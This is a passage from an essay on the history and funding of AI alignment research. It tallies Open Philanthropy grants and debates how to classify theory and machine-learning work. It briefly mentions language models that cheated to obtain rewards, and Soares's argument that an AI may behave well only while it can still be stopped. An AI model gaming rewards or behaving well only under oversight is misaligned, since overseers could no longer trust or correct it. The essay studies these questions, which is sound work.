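Five of the Berkeley grants supported the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The largest was $5,555,550 over five years to launch it. Open Philanthropy (2016) listed possible topics ranging from inverse reinforcement learning on text and video to conceptual questions about ideal value systems. Other money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit that gives researchers practical help. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017) describes a grant of $403,890 for services that universities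 find hard to pay for, such as web development and illustration.

In 2019 BERI received $250,000 to hire machine-learning engineers for the centre, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers* (2019). Good Ventures, a foundation, paid for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommended. Later that year Open Philanthropy recommended $705,000 more for BERI's work with the centre, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) lists $200,000 for the centre's graduate students and postdocs. The five grants total $7.11 million.

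Three more Berkeley grants, worth $3.71 million, were for machine-learning research:

- $1,450,016 for Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan to study how badly specified objectives make robots misbehave, as Open Philanthropy explained in 2017
- $1,145,000 for Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar to work on robustness and interpretability, listed in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* (2018)
- $1,111,000 for Jacob Steinhardt's students to work on robustness, value learning and related topics, listed in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* (2019)

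Ought, which tested whether people can split up real questions the way amplification requires, received $525,000 in 2018 and $1 million in 2019. According to the reasons for the first grant, reprinted in Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* (2020), Ought planned to begin with conceptual research and prototypes and become more empirical later. The same employees could therefore have moved from theory to experiments without the organisation changing its purpose.

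### OpenAI's $30 million

The March 2017 grant to OpenAI, $10 million a year for three years, was larger than all the others combined. A month earlier, Farquhar had forecast that the whole field would spend $10.5 million in 2017.

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was for general support, and most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, since the funder's executive director would join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety and governance. Counting the full grant as money for ML-grounded safety research is therefore misleading. Even the part spent on safety work would not all count as ML-grounded, because Christiano and Amodei, who co-wrote the papers on amplification and debate, worked at OpenAI.

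One way to classify the grants is to count MIRI's general support as theory, the three professors' projects as ML, and the grants to Ought and the Berkeley centre as hybrids. CIRL itself was theory-first, but the centre's planned research was broader.

| Rule | Theory's share without OpenAI | With OpenAI's $30 million as ML |
|---|---|---|
| All hybrids to ML | 36% | 14% |
| Half each | 58% | 23% |
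| All hybrids to theory | 81% | 32% |
| Own class (theory / hybrid / ML) | 36% / 45% / 19% | 14% / 18% / 68% |

Without OpenAI's $30 million grant, the total is $19.2 million, and theory's share ranges from a clear minority to a large majority depending on how hybrids are counted. With the grant, theory's share is well below half under every rule. Counting only part of the grant as ML safety research gives a share between those in the two columns. If all hybrids count as theory, theory loses its majority once more than 39% of the grant is counted. Under the half-each rule, it loses its majority at 11%.

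The Berkeley centre accounts for most of the uncertainty in the first column. If its grants count as theory and only Ought remains a hybrid, theory's share is between 73% and 81%. MIRI's label is also uncertain. If half its money counts as ML because of its second agenda, the range in the first column falls from 36–81% to 18–63%.

### Which grants and which years?

The result also depends on the choice of these four recipients. Open Philanthropy funded others who worked on machine learning, including a deep-learning institute in Montreal that received $2.4 million, according to *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017). Another $2,325,000 went to young AI researchers through the programme described in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019). If both count as ML, theory's share without OpenAI falls from 36–81% to 29–65%.

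Ending the count in 2019 matters at least as much as the labels. In 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended $7,703,750 for MIRI, more than all of its earlier grants to MIRI combined. Adding this and the $1,593,333 that Ought received the same year would raise theory's lowest share from 36% to 51%.

Many of the grants also paid for work after 2019. Spreading each multi-year grant evenly over its term and counting only the months before 2020 leaves about $11 million of the $19.2 million. Theory's share is then between 41% and 88%, higher than before because two of the three ML grants began in late 2018 or late 2019, so most of that money was for the 2020s.

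### Staff at the end of 2016

By Farquhar's count, at the end of 2016 MIRI had seven research fellows and DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had only just arrived. He put OpenAI and Google Brain at 0.5 to 1.5, but didn't make clear whether this was for each company or for both together. The companies therefore had the equivalent of 3.5 to 7 full-time researchers, and MIRI's fellows made up 50–67% of the combined total.

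If all seven worked on theory and everyone in industry worked on ML, theory had at least half of the staff. But if MIRI's fellows split their time equally between its two agendas, as MIRI had planned for that period, theory's share was 25–33%. MIRI's second agenda makes a larger difference to this share than any of the four programmes discussed above. These figures leave out universities, including Berkeley, where much of the work on assistance games took place.

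Figures for 2018 and 2019 are much patchier. Levine and Dragan each planned to spend about a fifth of their time on their Berkeley project, with help from four graduate students, for a total of roughly four and a half people. Ought intended to hire up to four employees by 2020, probably a web developer, a research engineer, an operations manager and another researcher. MIRI hoped in 2016 to double its research team. These plans date from different years, so adding them up would not give a staff count for 2018 or 2019.

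Publication counts can't substitute for staff counts. Riedel and Deibel name the Berkeley centre, the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and OpenAI as the largest contributors of technical papers. MIRI is not on this list, but an organisation that keeps its research private could employ many theorists and still publish very little.

A headcount also needs a rule for people who do both kinds of work. Dragan and Abbeel co-wrote the CIRL paper, which is theory-first, and both led projects that received ML grants. Christiano worked at OpenAI on training methods while he developed the argument for amplification. Counting each person once, under their main employer, would put Christiano on the ML side and leave out most of his theoretical work.

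### Results that hold under every rule

The label affects the counts least in 2014, when nearly all technical research on AI safety was theory-first because MIRI did most of it and the four programmes had not begun. Critics who say the field started with abstract theory are right about that year, although the theorists were a handful of people with a budget of under $1 million.

The fall in MIRI's share of the field's spending between 2015 and 2016 also doesn't depend on how the hybrids are labelled, since none of the four programmes was in its budget. Its share would have fallen even if everyone else had also been doing theory, so the fall is evidence that the field was becoming more diverse, but not that it was turning to machine learning.

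For 2016 to 2019, no majority for either side holds under every rule, unless the count includes a good part of OpenAI's $30 million or gives great weight to one or two very highly cited ML papers. Nor can the grants show when the balance shifted. Leaving out OpenAI, theory's share of the money that Open Philanthropy awarded to MIRI, Berkeley and Ought changed as follows:

| Year of award | All hybrids to ML | All hybrids to theory |
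|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 8% | 100% |
| 2017 | 67% | 74% |
| 2018 | 0% | 31% |
| 2019 | 45% | 81% |

The figure for 2016 depends almost entirely on how one labels the grant that launched the Berkeley centre. Between 2016 and 2017, funding shifts sharply towards theory under one labelling rule but away from it under the other. The minimum for theory in 2018 is zero because MIRI was still spending a three-year grant from 2017.

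## Does dividing the field into theory and machine learning describe it correctly?

Relabelling a few grants can move theory's share of the funding from 36% to 81%, which suggests that the categories may be flawed. "Theory-first" and "ML-grounded" each describe both how researchers work and what they study, and some research fits neither label.

### Theory about machine learning

The agenda that MIRI added in 2016 is the clearest example of work that doesn't fit this division. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) sets out eight research topics, all about systems that learn. The topics include how to train a system to imitate a person doing a difficult job, and how to build one that stops once it has achieved its goal well enough.

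Another topic was how a system could detect that its training examples do not settle a question. Taylor and colleagues retell a classic parable in which the US Army trains a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well, but it has only learned to measure brightness, because all the Soviet tanks were photographed on sunny days and all the American tanks on cloudy ones. A better system would detect that it had no examples of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask someone for guidance.

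Existing methods partly solve this problem. A Bayesian classifier, which represents its uncertainty as probabilities, could assign an uncertain label to a Soviet tank under cloud, but only if it had a variable for the light. An active learner keeps every rule that fits its examples and requests labels that would eliminate some of them, so it might request one for an American tank in sunshine. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one about 95% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance of making 100 decisions without one is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Taylor and colleagues wanted much stronger guarantees, such as "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", because a single error by a powerful system could be catastrophic.

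Taylor and colleagues analysed problems with learned systems and did not run experiments, so neither "theory" nor "ML" alone fully describes their agenda. They valued the agendas on either side of theirs. They thought agent foundations put more weight on designing reliable reasoners in general, while *Concrete Problems* did more to build on existing research.

The mismatch affects headcounts too. In May 2016, MIRI assigned three people, half of its team, to spend most of their time on the new agenda for at least a year (MIRI, 2016). Its strategy update that August named five people who would work on the new agenda and six who would continue the older research (MIRI, 2016). Counting all eleven as theorists may correctly describe how they worked, but it misstates what five of them worked on.

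### Experiments on people

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell proposed testing debate without any machine learning, by having people play the AI debaters. Researchers who study how people use computers often use a similar method, the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person operates the system. In Irving and Askell's experiments, however, everyone would know that the debaters were people.

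Irving and Askell had a practical reason, which was that safety experiments with trained systems in 2019 were mostly limited to video games, robotics and small grid worlds. Problems with human judgement might appear only when people argue in ordinary language about questions that involve their values, which the AI of the time could not do well. Irving and Askell suspected that debate helps only judges above some threshold. It would help a judge who follows arguments carefully and gives up a bias once somebody points it out, but a judge who enjoys hearing their prejudices confirmed would do worse than without debate, because the debaters would learn to confirm them. They stressed that this was only an intuition, and nobody can find out which side of the threshold most people are on by proving theorems or training networks.

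They cited Factored Cognition, Ought's project on splitting up questions, as earlier work of this kind.

These experiments don't fit the usual split between theory and machine learning. Their experimental method suggests ML, but they study people rather than trained networks or idealised agents. In the count of Open Philanthropy's grants, Ought was classed as a hybrid largely because no other category fitted better. It received only about 8% of the money outside OpenAI, but the lack of a category for research on people matters more than that share suggests. Amplification depends on whether people can split up hard questions, and debate depends on whether they can recognise a lie when somebody exposes it.

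### Proofs and arguments

"Theory" covers both mathematics and conceptual argument, which differ in how easily other people can check them. Joe Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher, drew this distinction while considering whether AI could safely take over alignment research. If people can't tell good research from bad, they can't rely on an AI to do it. He divided research by how people evaluate it:

- In "number-go-up" research, they ask whether a clear numerical measure has improved.
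- In "normal science", they ask whether a result is interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data and whether the mathematics is correct.
- In "conceptual research", they have neither experiments nor proofs to rely on and have to judge the work by thinking about it. Philosophy and forecasting the distant future are typical examples.

Carlsmith groups mathematics with biology and physics because people have strong, established ways of checking mathematical work. He thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement in conceptual research. On his account, a theorem about logical uncertainty has more in common with an experiment on a neural network than with an essay about what a superintelligence would want.

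The history of the four programmes supports him. Researchers found and fixed the error in the prover-estimator theorem, but thoughtful people still disagree about whether Christiano or Yudkowsky was right about amplification.

However, a single paper can contain both. The 2018 theorem about debate is correct, but it doesn't show how closely a human judge resembles a polynomial-time algorithm. A proof shows what follows from a model, but whether the model fits real AI is often still a conceptual question.

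This helps to explain why critics of "theory" mean different things by the word. Aschenbrenner doubted MIRI's abstract mathematics, while some of the people interviewed for *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* were more worried about informal arguments. A field could have too much of one and too little of the other, which a single percentage for theory would not show.

### The disagreements behind the split

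The strongest reason to keep the split is that it used to follow real disagreements, including one about deep learning. *MIRI update and fundraising case* described MIRI as relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI without new methods "more theoretically principled" than the machine learning of the day. MIRI thought that the designs anyone could align were a small part of a very wide space of possible AI systems, and it wanted the first generally intelligent systems to be among them. That gave MIRI a reason to do theory, just as Christiano's hopes for aligning prosaic AGI gave him a reason to think about trained networks.

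This was partly a disagreement about how people would build advanced AI, and events have favoured Christiano there, since the most capable systems of 2026 are trained neural networks. In *Prosaic AI alignment*, a ten-year retrospective on Christiano's essay, Morgan S (2026) writes that the essay shaped the field's default approach, though people have since forgotten his reasons. But the success of deep learning does not resolve MIRI's other doubt, about whether anyone could align such systems.

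Researchers also disagreed about whether experiments on weak systems are informative about strong ones. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares compared the problem to choosing a dictator. A country might first make Bob the mock dictator of his town and watch how he behaves. But people in the town can still stop him, so his good conduct there is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Similarly, an AI that cannot yet overpower anyone is in a different situation from one that can. Soares concluded that researchers would need a theory of how the AI thinks, and that the theory would have to work the first time it really mattered. He was not optimistic, because even a theory with a long record of excellent predictions can fail in new conditions, as Newtonian mechanics would for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light.

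One commenter replied with the example of the Wright brothers, who started from published aerodynamic data, discovered that much of it was wrong and collected their own. The commenter argued that they solved control quickly once they had a glider good enough to test it on, and that nobody could have solved it on paper beforehand. This is a good argument for experiments in general but a weaker answer to Soares. The brothers could learn from a bad flight and try again, while he was worried about a failure that nobody would survive to learn from.

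The disagreement continues, but it no longer separates theorists from experimenters. Hubinger, writing for colleagues at Anthropic in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), thought that most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones. A researcher can work only on experiments and still share much of Soares's doubt about how far the results extend. Knowing that a researcher did theory was a fair clue in 2016 to what they believed about deep learning and experiments, but it is a much poorer clue now.

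### "What just happened?"

Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind and then OpenAI, made a related distinction in his 2026 essay series *What just happened?*. In the opening retrospective, he argued that science advances through new concepts, which connect to form a new way of seeing a subject, and that alignment researchers had wasted effort trying to win over sceptics in machine learning.

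Ngo explains what he means in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, where an ontology is a stock of basic concepts. In the machine-learning ontology of the 2010s, designers gave an agent its goals through a reward function, so the idea of telling an AI what to do in plain English did not fit. Neither did "situational awareness", an AI's knowledge of what it is and where it is running. Language models later made both ideas commonplace. Ngo concludes that alignment researchers should have spent less time translating their ideas for people in machine learning.

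His much harsher sequel is about what he calls pragmatic alignment. He describes a circle of people who justified projects by their expected effects on the world and almost never challenged each other's poor justifications. Scalable oversight, in his view, was the halfway stage. Amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling gave researchers theoretical reasons to work on RLHF, but the engineering stopped following the theory almost immediately. He thinks a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done very little in the RLHF papers differently. For example, Christiano's case for amplification relied heavily on the safety of imitating people, yet researchers added reinforcement learning because it improved performance.

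Ngo gives similar examples from three companies. OpenAI researchers justified WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly by arguing that looking things up would make models more honest, and its code and methods then went into ChatGPT. DeepMind presented its chatbot Sparrow as alignment work, and Sparrow was later important to the development of Gemini. Anthropic's first paper described building a general assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly, and Ngo objects that the company was creating the thing it then had to align. He says RLHF was supposed to be the first step towards better methods of oversight, but that "to a first approximation" those methods never came.

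Much of this fits the record. The single step of reward modeling reached products, but the recursion mostly did not. Debate training at Google DeepMind in 2026 is a small exception so far. Ngo's claims about motives are harder to check. He admits that he cannot tell which of Anthropic's researchers were sincere and is not confident that faster AI progress has been bad for the world. His main complaint is that people achieved the opposite of what they said they wanted and nobody held them to account.

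Ngo distinguishes research that aims at understanding from research that makes a system work better, so he is not simply siding with theory against machine learning. He praises the early work of Chris Olah's team at Anthropic, which studied the inner workings of trained networks, and he has seen no significant insight so far in the complexity theory of debate.

Readers of the essays raised several objections:

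- A fair judgement needs a comparison with a world in which nobody had tried to do alignment research in public, and capabilities might have advanced nearly as fast there.
- A deep understanding of intelligence would probably help people build more capable AI too. Ngo replied that he does expect such work to favour alignment, but that he still had to explain why.
- MIRI was a poor model of clear thinking, since around 2013 it had planned to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team. Ngo answered that this plan failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve agent foundations.
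- One early contributor to agent foundations called it an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy with little connection to the AI that companies are building.

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to the retrospective, argues that new concepts rarely displace old ones until experiments favour them, as the Michelson–Morley experiment favoured Einstein over Newton. Alignment researchers had their arguments long before they had such evidence, which came from trained networks, including language models that cheated to obtain rewards. If that is right, the ideas Ngo admires gained much of their acceptance from the kind of work he thinks the field overvalued.

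According to a comment on the sequel, the commenter's research group discussed several ways to make language models more capable in early 2023, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. The group published none of them and continued working on theory, and it had trouble keeping staff and finding money. People get almost no credit for choosing not to do something. Counts of papers and grants also miss these choices, so they undercount anyone who held back for safety's sake.

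### A grid of method and target

One alternative to the split is to record method and target separately. With a column for people, the programmes as they stood in 2019 look like this:

| | Idealised agents | Trained networks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proof or argument** | Agent foundations, assistance games | Amplification, debate, recursive reward modeling, MIRI's 2016 machine-learning agenda | The essay on HCH, on one reading |
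| **Experiment** | The simulations in the CIRL paper | Reward modeling, the 2018 amplification paper, the digit experiment in the debate paper | Ought's trials, Irving and Askell's proposal |

Two raters should agree more often about these cells than about the old labels. Suppose one rater calls a paper theory because it contains no experiments, and the other calls it ML because it is about neural networks. On the grid, they would give the same two answers and put the paper in the same cell. But they have to agree on two questions. If they agree on 90% of papers for each question, and their disagreements are unrelated, they agree on both for only 81%. Raters would still disagree about assistance games, because surveys already interpret the target of that work in different ways.

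The grid also removes the need for a labelling rule. Judged individually, four of the ten well-known papers are arguments or proofs about idealised agents, two (on debate and recursive reward modeling) are mainly arguments about trained networks, and four belong with experiments on trained networks. So six rest mainly on proof or argument, and six are about trained networks. These counts would seem contradictory under the old split, but they overlap because the papers on debate and recursive reward modeling belong to both groups.

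Target does seem to have predicted which programmes would reach language models first. Researchers had applied reward modeling to them by 2019, amplification by 2021 and debate by 2023. Assistance games, the only one of the four about idealised agents, followed in about 2025. Method helps with prediction too, since the only programme that already rested on experiments ended up in products. But four programmes are very few to generalise from, and such patterns are easy to find afterwards. The grid also doesn't predict whether a method will make powerful AI safe.

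### Stokes's grid

In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the political scientist Donald Stokes sorted research by two other criteria, whether it is meant to advance fundamental understanding and whether it is meant for practical use. Niels Bohr studied the structure of the atom only to understand it, Thomas Edison worked on electric lighting only for its practical use, and Louis Pasteur wanted both to prevent disease and spoilage and to understand the microbes that caused them.

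Reward modeling fits best in Edison's quadrant, because the aim of the 2017 paper was to make a training method work. Recursive reward modeling probably belongs there too, since it is mostly a plan for a useful method. Assistance games and debate fit in Pasteur's quadrant. Amplification could fit in either, depending on whether a rater is thinking of the training loop or the analysis of HCH.

Stokes's question about understanding is close to the one that matters to Ngo, but raters would often disagree about the answers. Nearly all alignment research has a practical aim in the end, so the question about use separates very little of it. Even agent foundations is hard to classify. According to Ngo, Soares described MIRI's approach as asking what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler, and Yudkowsky warned readers not to look for direct links to applications.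 One rater would therefore put agent foundations with Bohr, and another, who knew that MIRI was trying to prevent a catastrophe, would put it with Pasteur. Raters would have to judge motives, which Ngo and the people he criticises disagree about.

Contemporaries can also be wrong about which work is fundamental. A commenter on the retrospective gave the example of game theory. In the 1940s a reviewer thought later generations might rank John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's book among the major scientific achievements of the half-century. Thomas Schelling considered himself more of a practitioner, but the commenter thought his work had proved more fruitful. The commenter also doubted that understanding reliably does more good than tinkering, and compared atomic physics with penicillin. If Ngo is right, research that seeks understanding should eventually do more for alignment than research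 that doesn't, but it is too early to check.

### Assumptions about advanced AI

The remaining option is to sort research by what it assumes about how people will build advanced AI. Amplification, debate and both kinds of reward modeling assume methods much like today's. Assistance games and agent foundations assume nothing about how the machine works inside, although many supporters of agent foundations hoped that AI would come from better-understood methods.

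Raters would agree easily when researchers state their assumptions. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a workshop talk on MIRI's second agenda, lists the assumption that future AI "might be substantially similar to present-day machine learning systems". Raters would therefore give it the same label as Christiano's work, even though most tallies would put MIRI and OpenAI on opposite sides. Many papers state no assumption, so raters would have to guess. They would also need to distinguish the assumption from the researcher's beliefs. Christiano, for example, made prosaic AGI his priority without being sure that it would come.

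Ngo points out a case that doesn't fit this division well. He is now enthusiastic about agent foundations as a way to align AI built from neural networks, which combines an ordinary assumption about building AI with an unusual method of aligning it. He blames part of the confusion on the phrase "prosaic AI alignment", which can mean the alignment of prosaic AI or a prosaic way of doing alignment. A rater would include Ngo's preferred research only if they took the phrase in the first sense.

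Sorting proposals this way predicts their results about as well as the target column of the grid does, and for the same reason. Researchers could test proposals about trained networks on each new generation of language models. But reward modeling, amplification and debate shared an assumption and had very different results, so the sort is little help in predicting which of them would succeed. It is also becoming less useful, because almost everyone now works on the assumption that advanced AI will be a trained network.

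The grid of method and target is the best of these replacements for counting research from before 2020. Raters can fill it in from the papers, without guessing at anyone's motives or beliefs, and it has room for Ought. Its top row still combines theorems with conceptual arguments, so anyone interested in Carlsmith's distinction would need to divide that row in two. The 2018 debate paper would then have entries in three cells, for its theorem, its arguments about human judges and its experiment with handwritten digits.
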